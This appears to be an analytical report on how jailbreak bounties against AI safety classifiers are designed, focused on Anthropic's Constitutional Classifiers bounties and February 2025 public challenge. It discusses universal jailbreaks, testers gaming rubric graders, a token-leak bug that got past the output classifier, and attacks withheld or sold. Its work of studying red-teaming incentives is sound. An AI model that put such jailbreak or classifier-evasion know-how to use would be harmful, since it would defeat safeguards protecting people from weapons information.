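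Sridhar and Ng found a much weaker response to money. They used HackerOne data from 2014 to 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports, and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, which means a 10% rise in payments would bring only 1% to 2% more reports. They concluded that researchers work largely for other reasons. However, they counted trivial and critical flaws equally, and they say that the lack of data on severity probably makes the estimate too low. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care least about price and that the best researchers care more. Together, the two studies suggest that money has little effect on ordinary finds and a large effect on rare, difficult ones, which surely include universal jailbreaks of well-defended models.

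Paying the same people more may achieve less than recruiting new people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Within one programme, the probability of a researcher's k-th find fell as k^−1.85, while the cumulative reward rose as k^1.40. The expected payoff, the product of the two, fell as k^−0.45, so by the tenth find it was about a third of its value at the first. Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff rose slightly, which gives researchers a reason to switch programmes.

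The total number of finds grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues explain this by the different skills and mindset that each person brings, and they advise programmes to spend resources on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. The correlation could also arise because programmes with many easy bugs attract more people, and they had no data on how many hours researchers worked. *On Bounties and Boffins* (Trail of Bits, 2019) describes a market in which a few researchers file the most and best reports and earn most of the money, so recruiting widely is partly a way of finding those few.

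A decline in finds is also hard to interpret because researchers move on. In the data from Maillart and colleagues, discoveries fell with time since launch as t^−0.4, a drop of about 60% between the first week and the tenth. Sridhar and Ng found that older programmes received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than younger ones, when the median was four. The remaining bugs may be harder to find, or the testers may have gone elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. Sridhar and Ng, who had more data and tried to correct for reverse causation, found no significant effect of new programmes on existing ones.

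### Rivals, rankings and secrecy

Many bounties pay only the first person to report a weakness. A tester who expects a one-in-three chance that someone else will report first should therefore value a $15,000 prize at $10,000. The 100-hour attempt then breaks even only if success is otherwise certain. The rule also encourages people to submit an attack as soon as it qualifies, even if another week of work might make it stronger. Its advantage, which Schechter relied on, is that testers who delay reporting a weakness risk losing the prize.

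Economists have long worried that each competitor in a contest tries less hard as more join, and in some models the ideal number is two. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, weighed this loss of effort against the greater chance that someone will find an exceptional solution. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the trade-off on 9,661 contests over 645 problems at TopCoder, a platform where software developers compete to write algorithms. Extra competitors lowered scores across the whole range, but the winning score fell less than the others. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where the best approach was uncertain, they raised the winning score.

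Breaking a new jailbreak defence is an uncertain problem of this kind, so opening a bounty to many people is probably right. But many of them are then likely to make only a light effort, so the headcount will overstate how hard the group tried.

A prize for the best attack, rather than for any attack above a threshold, gives the leaders a reason to keep improving while a rival is close behind, but gives those well behind little reason to continue. A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials on innovation, describes another study of TopCoder in which rising competition weakened the incentive to work hard but had a negligible effect on the least skilled. This is a problem for a red-teaming campaign, which needs high effort from skilled attackers more than from the least skilled.

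What testers learn about each other matters too. Suppose two testers think there is a 50% chance that a defence is breakable and that, if it is, each has a 50% chance of breaking it in each of two rounds. The prize is $15,000. In the two-period example that Halac and colleagues use, the value of working in the second round after failing in the first depends on the rules:

- If the organisers announce every result and the first finder takes the whole prize, two failures cut the testers' belief to 20%, and the second round is worth $1,125 to each of them.
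- If the organisers keep results secret but still pay only the first finder, it is worth about $940, because the prize may already be gone.
- If they keep results secret and split the prize equally among all who succeed, it is worth about $1,560.

A tester whose second round costs $1,300 would continue only under the last rule. Secrecy helps there because the tester doesn't learn that the other has failed. If the other has succeeded, the defence is certainly breakable and half the prize is still available. Halac and colleagues show that this design isn't always the best. The organiser in their model also wants only one success, whereas a developer would like to know about several different attacks.

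### Partial credit and payment by volume

Paying per question, as Sharma and colleagues did in their bounty, can lead a tester to stop just short of a universal jailbreak. A tester might earn $1,500 for each of ten questions and value their time at $100 an hour. After succeeding on eight, they will stop if they expect the last two to take 20 hours each, because they would spend $2,000 worth of time on each to earn $1,500. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same 40 hours would earn them the full $15,000.

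An all-or-nothing rule would also deter people who doubt that they can finish, so the developer would hear less about narrower jailbreaks. Partial credit gives the developer a better record of near misses, but it gives attackers less incentive to find a universal jailbreak. A developer could pay for each answer and add a large bonus for the complete set.

Paying for every successful break, however narrow, pushes testers further towards attacks that take little effort. At $500 a break, someone who finds one weakness and submits 20 variants of it earns $10,000. The campaign then records 20 successes, though nobody has tried an approach that needs 100 hours. Refusing to pay for duplicates limits this incentive, but graders must then decide which attacks count as the same.

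### Attacks that testers keep back

A tester who has found an attack has a financial reason to report it only if the bounty exceeds what they could gain by selling it, using it later or building a reputation with it, after allowing for legal risk.

Buyers outside bounty programmes can offer high prices. Zerodium, a company that buys exploits, offered up to $1 million for attacks on the anonymity software Tor, according to Cybersecurity Ventures' *Bug Bounty Blog*. A jailbreak that the developer can patch within days is presumably worth much less. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other sectors. That fits a suggestion by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, that some researchers sell flaws that criminals can easily profit from. But financial companies may have better security, and the estimate wasn't significant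 at the 5% level. A dishonest tester can also report a flaw and then sell it before the company fixes it. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attacks using the flaw appear before the patch.

Testers can also earn more by waiting for the next campaign. Anthropic raised its top prize from $15,000 to $25,000. A tester who foresaw the increase would have gained on average by holding back an attack that had more than a 60% chance of still working and still being new.

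Testers who want recognition care about what they may publish. According to Sridhar and Ng, engagement rose dramatically for companies on HackerOne when they began to disclose the vulnerabilities researchers had found. Strict confidentiality removes that recognition. Developers have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but they could still credit its finder, under a pseudonym if necessary, as Ozment proposes. Legal fears can also stop testers from reporting what they find. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading researchers, nearly a quarter had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no policy protecting people who reported one.

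It is hard to measure how often jailbreakers withhold attacks, because a campaign's records look the same whether someone withheld an attack or nobody had one. Better attacks are worth more elsewhere, so the withheld attacks are probably stronger than the reported ones.

### Curiosity, status and attacks that are good enough

An obvious objection is that many testers don't calculate this way. People reported software flaws for free long before bounties were common, because they enjoyed the work or wanted the reputation. The low elasticity that Sridhar and Ng found is consistent with this. In a 2015 field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani, as summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, a preference for competing was associated with a doubling of problem-solving performance, an effect as large as that of cash.

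Motives such as fun and fame weaken the participation model considerably, because a curious tester may spend $10,000 worth of time on an attack that is unlikely to succeed. These motives do less to solve the problem of the payout threshold, because the fun and fame come mostly from getting past the defence. Raising an answer about a chemical process from half the detail to nine-tenths is dull work that few people would admire.

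A better defence of thresholds is that real attackers also stop when an attack is good enough, because they want to get on with the rest of their plan. Clymer and colleagues include this limit in their risk model as a distribution of how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt. If the threshold matches what the attacker needs, tester and attacker stop at about the same point, and it matters little that nobody built a stronger attack. The match is closest when the harm takes few steps, or when the attacker has enough training to fill in missing detail from textbooks.

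The problem is worst when the attacker is a novice attempting a long process. In the earlier 20-step example, more reliable answers turned a hopeless attempt into a realistic one. Detail and correctness differ, but such an attacker clearly has strong reason to keep improving a jailbreak after a tester has no reason to continue. A threshold can also be too high. Someone who needs one piece of malicious code doesn't need a method that answers ten questions, and testers whose pay depends on answering all ten have little reason to look for a jailbreak that produces only that code.

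Clymer and colleagues ask their red team to raise the estimated risk as much as possible, with no fixed cut-off. If pay followed that objective, testers would keep improving an attack as long as each improvement raised the estimated risk enough for the extra pay to cover their time. The developer would then need a good estimate of how much each improvement helps a real attacker, which is harder to produce than a count of rubric items.

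## One bounty campaign in detail: Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first bounty on its safeguard classifiers ran for two months in 2024. Anthropic claimed that testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues published enough about the recruitment, payments, reports and hours for outsiders to judge how much of that result reflects the strength of the defence. One team later found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025.

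### From 800 applicants to 183 testers

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their availability, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, scored the applicants' written answers from 1 to 5. The selection would have removed people who wrote careless or alarming answers, but with about half of the applicants invited, it can't have singled out the few best jailbreakers, who may not write the best applications anyway.

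Fewer than half of the people invited did much testing. Sharma and colleagues counted testers as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. An estimated 183 qualified, though someone could meet that standard in an hour. The rule could also exclude a very careful attacker who was blocked only twice, but that is unlikely with a system that blocked so much.

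It isn't clear why the other 222 dropped out. If they were a random selection of the people invited, the only loss was a smaller sample. If they were busy, well-paid people who decided the task wasn't worth their time, the cohort lost some of its strongest members. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute red-teamed other prototypes, so some practised attackers were also working outside the bounty.

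Even if the 183 testers had been a random sample, their results would be consistent with a success rate of up to 1.6%, and the sample was far from random. Testers chose to apply, Anthropic selected among the applicants, and those it selected chose whether to persist. Any resulting bias may have carried over to Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, which started with researchers from this programme.

### How many hours they worked

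The estimate of hours counts a whole block of time if a tester sends any query in it, so it depends heavily on the length of the blocks. A tester who sends one query at 10:05 and another at 10:50 gets credit for 20 minutes if the blocks last ten minutes, and for an hour if they last an hour.

The researchers paid testers $50 to report their hours in a survey during the campaign, and told them the payment didn't depend on their answers. They fitted the block length to the total hours reported in 69 responses, then used that length for all testers.

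This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case 100,000 times. To check whether such intervals were reliable, Sharma and colleagues split the respondents 1,000 times into a group of 45, which they used to fit the block length, and a group of 24, whose total they tried to predict. The intervals needed a nominal coverage of 99.9% to contain the correct total 90% of the time. An ordinary 90% bootstrap interval would therefore have been much too narrow, and the published interval corrects for this.

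The estimate of testing hours doesn't correct for testers who exaggerate. If every respondent overstated their hours by a quarter, the true mean would be about 3,800 hours. The headline figure of 3,000 hours comes from the bottom of the estimate's interval, so it leaves some margin for exaggeration. Automated queries matter less, since excluding those that were likely automated changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

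Dividing 4,720 hours by 183 active testers gives about 26 hours each, or three hours a week for two months. The lower and upper ends of the interval give 18 and 41 hours each. Sharma and colleagues don't break the hours down by tester, so the average could reflect either a steady effort by most testers or several hundred hours by a few and very little by the rest.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 at the ends of the interval. Almost $3,000 of this went on the survey, leaving about $92,000 in bounties, or roughly $500 for each of the 183 active testers. But testers filed only 113 reports, so at least 70 testers filed none and earned at most the survey fee.

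The stopping model uses the pay a tester expects beforehand. An optimistic tester may have expected a good chance at $15,000, but people who knew what such work usually pays would probably have expected closer to $20 an hour, which is poor pay for an experienced security consultant.

### What the reports contained

Of the 113 reports, the organisers marked 17 as not applicable. Sharma and colleagues removed nine more that attacked the wrong domain and two that later submissions had replaced, which left 85 for analysis. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded baseline, but nine contained answers to more than six at that level. When the researchers required the baseline's full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports.

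To pass, an answer needed only half the detail of a typical unguarded answer, which covered about two-thirds of the items on the rubric. An answer could therefore pass with about a third of the items, or four on a 12-item rubric.

The nine best reports each answered seven, eight or nine of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak requires covering the "vast majority" of queries, which some of these reports may have done, but none was detailed enough. The finding that there was no universal jailbreak therefore depends at least as much on the standard of detail as on the number of questions answered.

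The headline result also depends on which questions were on the list. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question but only four passed the hardest, so at most four could have passed all ten. With one fewer hard question, the same attacks might have produced a different result. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. This is the right principle, but it leaves the developer a lot of room in choosing the list.

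Nine reports had at least seven answers each, or at least 63 in total. At a flat $1,500 per answer, a tenth of the maximum bounty, those answers alone would have cost $94,500, which is more than the $92,000 total that also covered the other 76 reports. Anthropic must either have paid less than a flat tenth per answer for incomplete sets or left some passing answers unpaid. If the pay per answer rose towards the end of a set, testers who had eight answers had more reason to work on the last two than they would under a flat rate.

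### Credit without much harm

Many of the answers that passed were less dangerous than their scores suggest. In the most serious reports, testers earned credit mostly by asking harmless-sounding questions close to the target, or by getting the model to write answers so long that they happened to cover many rubric items. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a question about a biological toxin, where the pass mark was 5 items out of 12. Two submissions scored 5 and 8, compared with 10 for an unguarded answer, although neither submission mentioned the toxin or the plant it comes from.

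The grading procedure made this easy because it only counted rubric items. In later evaluations, Sharma and colleagues added a final check in which a model judged whether the text answered the original question, but they didn't use it in the bounty. The feedback rules may have made things worse. Testers never saw their scores and had only one retry, so a careful tester had good reason to lengthen answers in case they were just below the pass mark.

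A further experiment shows how far some testers had moved from the original questions. The researchers took a random 10% of the queries from the campaign and ran them through several versions of the system:

| Version of the system | Share of queries with a passing answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Ordinary refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on prompts | 2% |
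| Refusal training and classifiers on prompts and answers | 0.5% |

Most of the protection clearly came from the classifiers, since ordinary refusal training made little difference to these queries. But about 84% of the queries would have failed even against a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think this is because testers changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Some of the failed queries were presumably also probes, or opening messages in longer exchanges. The number of queries in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to the number of serious attacks.

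Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system and that the safeguards held up well. Their manual review supports this. The novice they worry about probably couldn't turn a general answer about a harmless process into a working method for a dangerous one, though a trained chemist sometimes could. The researchers also worked for the developer, and they don't report what share of the passing answers they judged to be of little use.

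Even if they are right about the answers, the 4,720 hours of red-teaming are weaker evidence because some testers exploited the grading. A tester who can get paid for a long answer to a harmless question has less reason to look for a real jailbreak. The hours spent beating the rubric are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stand up to someone who wanted usable instructions.

The payout threshold may also have hidden stronger attacks, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The best reports did much worse at full detail than at half, which is consistent with this. However, the results would look similar if the defence let general information through but blocked the specifics, or if testers had simply collected rubric items. A further test could pay some testers for full detail and check whether their answers improved.

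### The system behind the result

One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that an implementation error had let testers see up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked.

Not counting the report as a success is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but it should count against a claim about a whole deployed system, because the same error in a released product would have let users, including criminals, get past the defences until somebody noticed it. Sharma and colleagues do conclude that red-teaming has to cover the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

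The tested system, a prototype tuned for robustness, was also unfit for release because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

Sharma and colleagues later built better classifiers. A version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the sampled bounty queries than the prototype had, but the testers had written those queries to get past the prototype. The researchers warn that the comparison may be unrepresentative because nobody had tried to break the new version. An automated test on attacks kept out of the training data has the same weakness, since no human attacker was adapting to the system's responses. The 3,000-hour result therefore applies to the prototype, and quoting it together with its successor's low refusal rate would be a mistake.

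Sharma and colleagues also note that they tested only a chatbot with a fixed list of questions, so the test does not show how the classifiers would perform in other products.

### The public challenge of February 2025

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Entrants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers to answer questions about chemical weapons, arranged in eight levels. For five days nobody passed all eight. On 9 February Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had passed them all, though without a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the end of the challenge, four entrants had passed all eight levels.

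Anthropic judged that one of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last one. The other two, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, each got detailed answers to every question, but neither had a single method that met the contest's criteria. Anthropic had offered $30,000 in prizes for the first finishers but paid $55,000 because it decided to reward all four.

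Anthropic's headline figures for the challenge were 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, which exclude everyone who failed to pass a single question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. Anthropic explained that it wanted to see how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience, but this filter selects people by success. The bounty had counted testers by activity, including those who made no progress. Leike's post had already given the figures of 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours a day before the challenge closed, so the final figures may not include all of the last day's work.

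These are the main differences between the two campaigns:

| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Defence | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Classifiers for chemical weapons, refusal rate not given |
| Entry | Screened applicants | Anyone |
| People counted | 183 who sent at least 15 queries and met at least 3 blocks | 339 who passed at least one question |
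| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 (over 10,000 for all users) |
| Task | Ten questions, each at half detail | Eight levels, with an automatic grader |
| Feedback | One retry per report for most of the campaign | A verdict on each submission |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 for first finishers, announced on the third day |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None, after one exclusion | One |

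The prototype may have been strong and its successor weak, since a system that refuses less will usually let more attacks through. But the challenge also drew far more people than the bounty, and its grader helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas after a real release it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched weaknesses. On the other hand, entrants had much less time than the bounty's testers, and there was no prize for the first two days.

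Two equally strong defences could also have produced these results by chance. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. At one per 10,000 hours, the figure for all users, the chance would be 62%. Differences in the people, the questions and the rewards make the comparison even less certain.

Unlike the bounty, the challenge established that a universal jailbreak existed for that system and that members of the public could find it within a week. Anthropic didn't publish how many hours the winning team needed. Anthropic's later *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a bug bounty on the first classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. That matches the public challenge but not the two-month bounty, so readers could easily think the two documents disagree about the same test.

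### A jailbreaker who declined to compete

A bug in the public challenge's interface let some participants move through the levels without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing universal jailbreaks for new models.

In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny said that a modified version of an older jailbreak had worked on about four levels when the site stopped showing new questions. Pliny could then reach the end by resubmitting the same answer. Anthropic fixed the bug, said that nobody had won yet, and invited people to keep trying, but Pliny was back at the first level and saw little reason to start again.

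Pliny's main objection was that Anthropic was collecting attack data from the community for free and hadn't promised to publish it. Pliny expected the company to respond with a bounty and announced that money wouldn't be enough without open data. Anthropic added the prizes but didn't release the data, and Pliny didn't compete. The Latent Space show notes confirm both the demand and the refusal.

Pliny also complained that the automatic grader often passed bad answers and failed good ones. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, but that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. This suggests that the grader was consistent, but doesn't show that it was right, because it could have made the same mistakes when rerun.

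VentureBeat described the requirement for a single jailbreak that worked on all eight levels on the day the challenge opened, which is evidence against the view of one of the podcast's hosts that Anthropic added it later. Pliny made a better point by asking what counts as a single jailbreak when the wording has to change with every question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently with a single input. Anthropic's looser description required only a prompting strategy that worked on all eight questions, and the company had to use its judgement when it classed Senft-Grupp's method as borderline.

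Nobody can know whether Pliny would have won. Passing about four of eight levels is far short of a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had an obvious reason not to publish successful attacks along with detailed answers about chemical weapons. Still, this is a documented case of a skilled attacker staying out because of the terms, and a larger prize apparently would not have changed that. It matters when a campaign misses people who insist on publishing their methods, because novices can copy the jailbreaks they post.

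## Repeated campaigns with changed rewards: the later classifiers

After the first bounty and the public challenge, Anthropic kept testing newer classifiers, with larger prizes and eventually a set bonus for more detailed answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that, across four of these classifiers, the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses fell from each system to the next, and that nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak in the final one. These rates are weaker evidence of progress than they look, because they are based on very few finds and Anthropic changed much else between campaigns.

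### The May 2025 bounty

In May, Anthropic (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased set of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers from the first bounty could take part again, and other experienced red-teamers could apply for an invitation. Anthropic limited the number of participants so that it could respond to submissions quickly. The programme ran until 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums. This gives it some chance of learning about attacks by people who would never join a bounty.

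Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. It lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that are more universal or of higher quality. Anthropic calculates that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, but this leaves out the risk of finding nothing. A tester with a one-in-ten chance of the full reward would expect $52 an hour. The first bounty paid an average of about $20 an hour.

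Anthropic acknowledged that the bounty could become less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid for them. It planned to watch black markets for jailbreak sales, track the number of active testers, and raise the rewards if necessary. The bounty and other red-teaming had already revealed several ways to extract dangerous information, usually in badly degraded form, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for them. It didn't say how many people had taken part in the bounty or for how long.

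### Four systems and 21 serious weaknesses

Cunningham and colleagues tested these four systems:

- The split system has one classifier for prompts and another for answers, like the defences in the first bounty.
- The exchange system has a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt.
- The two-stage system runs a cheap exchange classifier on everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a stronger one.
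- The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that combines the probe's score with a classifier's.

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded baseline. A universal jailbreak has to get it to answer all eight.

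| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals and the significance tests below are this report's own calculations. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare, independent events. Testers found one vulnerability in the production system. If a campaign found 5.57 on average, it would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one or none, so the upper limit is 5.57 divided by 0.198 million queries, or 28.1 per million. The lower limit uses the average that would give a 2.5% chance of finding one or more. A single rate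 of 12 per million falls inside all four intervals.

Four of the split system's 13 vulnerabilities were universal jailbreaks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty's prototype, which had the same basic design but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the split system. The questions, prizes and testers also differed, but the difference in refusal rates is the obvious explanation for much of the contrast. All four newer systems refused less than 0.1% of real traffic, so their results, unlike the first bounty's, apply to defences that a company could realistically deploy.

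### Paying for stronger answers

The public challenge of February 2025 provides direct evidence that people stop at a pass mark. In the rubric scores Anthropic published, passing answers averaged within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. On the fifth question, the pass mark was 5, passing answers averaged 5.1, and answers from an unguarded model averaged 8.6. Anthropic thinks this is largely because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. They were racing for a prize, so they had even less reason than bounty testers to keep working on a question. The scores therefore don't show how much detail the same people could have extracted with more work.

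Anthropic revised its bounty before testing the two-stage system and kept the new rules for the production system. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more than before for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. Testers also received sample questions with their rubrics and could query the model without using up credits.

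If an attack earns $20,000, strengthening one answer enough to qualify for the multiplier would add $1,000. For a tester whose time is worth $100 an hour, that justifies at most ten hours of work, or five if the attempt has an even chance of failing. The May 2025 bounty already paid more for higher-quality jailbreaks, but Anthropic didn't specify how much more, so the gain over the old rules is unclear. On its own, the multiplier is a small incentive for anyone who has to work on the answers one at a time.

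The multiplier is a stronger incentive for a tester who can improve the method itself. If one change strengthened all eight answers, the $20,000 award would grow by $8,000 with additive bonuses or about $9,500 with compounding ones, which would justify 80 to 95 hours of work. The incentive almost disappears for attacks that earn little. On a $2,000 award, a stronger answer adds $100, which justifies one hour.

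The higher maximum probably matters more than the multiplier, because it affects people who have found nothing yet. Suppose a capable tester would need 100 hours on average to find a particular weakness, and thinks it 50% likely that such a weakness exists. Under the stopping model, the tester would not start for $15,000, but would search for up to about 41 hours for $25,000 and about 92 hours for $35,000.

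The multiplier fixes only part of the payout problem. It gives testers no reason to go beyond 75% of the detail, though a novice attempting a long process would want more. The bonus also depends on rubric items, which testers in the first bounty had often met without getting usable instructions. Sample rubrics let honest testers check whether they have reached 75%, but they also make it easier to tailor submissions to the grader.

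The multiplier doesn't measure accuracy directly either, and jailbreaks can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It scored 74% without an attack, and 49% and 32% under two different attacks. An answer may therefore contain most of the expected terms and still be wrong. A jailbreak that kept the model's accuracy high would be far more valuable to a criminal, but it would raise the tester's multiplier only if the answers also covered more rubric items.

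It is hard to say whether the bonus changed what testers did. Cunningham and colleagues report that sample questions and rubrics improved the quality of submissions, but they don't report how many answers reached 75% or how the average level of detail compared with earlier campaigns. Running the old and new rules on the same system with similar testers would have been the cleanest test.

### Did the rate really fall?

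Anthropic announced the production system as "substantially more robust" and said it had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested. Its observed rate is about a quarter of the split system's. To judge whether it is more robust, we need to know how often a gap that large would appear by chance.

The two campaigns together produced 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and the production system received 22.2% of those queries. If both systems had the same underlying rate, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of turning up in the production campaign. The probability that at most one of the 14 would do so is

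0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

This one-sided p-value is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so these counts alone don't establish that the production system is better. The 95% interval for its rate runs from less than 1% of the split system's rate to 1.8 times that rate. Without the single report, the p-value would have been 0.04, which is below the threshold.

Someone who began with a Jeffreys prior on each rate would now be about 92% confident that the production system's rate is lower, so the p-value of 0.15 is not evidence that the systems are equally good. The main problem is the campaign's small size. If the production system had received as many queries as the split system, with three or four finds, the p-value would have been 0.01 to 0.02.

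Comparing campaigns that had the same rules is fairer but leaves even fewer finds to compare. The split and exchange systems both came before the revision, and the p-value for the difference between them is 0.25. For the two-stage and production systems, which both came after it, the p-value is 0.51, so the counts provide essentially no evidence that the probe made the system harder to break.

Pooling the three systems that assess answers together with prompts (exchange, two-stage and production) gives a stronger result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the split system (p = 0.045). The grouping makes technical sense, but it was chosen after seeing the data and mixes two sets of rules, so the result should be treated as suggestive. It is also evidence for assessing prompts and answers together rather than for anything specific to the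 production system.

All of these tests assume that the finds are independent, but one tester may file several related attacks. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many people found the split system's 13 vulnerabilities. If five people found them and each person were counted once, the p-value for the comparison with the production system would rise from 0.15 to 0.60.

Other evidence also suggests that the production design is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose data had never been used in training. On these, a probe combined with a classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of classifiers that needed more compute. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, which explains why combining them helps. However, nobody was adapting their attacks to the new defence, and the researchers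 chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges, though equal weights did nearly as well. Together with the bounty results, these findings make an improvement likely, but its size is very uncertain.

### What else changed between campaigns

Even a clear difference in rates would not have been entirely due to the classifiers, because several other things changed:

- **The guarded model.** Anthropic went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, since Sharma and colleagues had found that classifiers provide most of the protection.
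- **The questions.** Four of the eight were new from the two-stage campaign onwards. In the first bounty, the easiest question had over seven times as many passing reports as the hardest, so replacing half the list could change the count considerably.
- **The rewards.** Higher pay for universal attacks should bring more effort. Lower pay for narrower ones could have the opposite effect on the count, because an attack that answers six questions is a high-risk vulnerability but may no longer be worth the trouble of writing up.
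- **Access and help.** Testers on the two later systems had free queries and sample rubrics, both of which make testing easier.
- **The cohort.** Some participants carried over from one programme to the next and gained experience with Anthropic's defences. Others may have left because they had stopped finding anything.

Some of these changes should have helped testers find more. If testers had better pay, more practice and clearer instructions, and still found less per query, the raw figures probably understate how much the defence improved.

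Free queries could make the comparison misleading in the other direction. A tester with free access can send 50 small variations to see what happens, instead of thinking before each query as a tester with limited credits would. The number of queries then rises faster than the thought behind them, so the rate per query falls even though the defence is no stronger. If free access doubled the number of queries for the same amount of work, the production system's 198,000 queries would be equivalent to 99,000 under the old terms. Its rate would be 10 per million instead of 5, and the p-value against the split system would be 0.46. If free access had multiplied queries by 3.7, the apparent improvement would disappear.

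The production campaign's 198,000 queries took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one query every 32 seconds. That pace suggests some testers were using scripts. Cunningham and colleagues don't give hours for the other three campaigns, so readers can't check whether the pace changed.

To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, they counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This filter is sensible when access is free, but it makes the measure of effort depend partly on the defence. A stricter classifier pushes more users over the 5% threshold, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the rate. The total would also omit a very careful tester who seldom triggers the classifier, even though that person might be the most dangerous in the cohort.

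### How long the attacks took

Cunningham and colleagues also asked testers how long their attacks had taken to develop. The four universal jailbreaks of the split system took an average of 27 hours, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange system took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours, and the only one in the production system took 30 hours.

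These numbers don't form a trend, because the first two concern universal jailbreaks and the other two concern the broader class of high-risk vulnerabilities, which should take less time to find. Two of the four figures also come from a single attack each.

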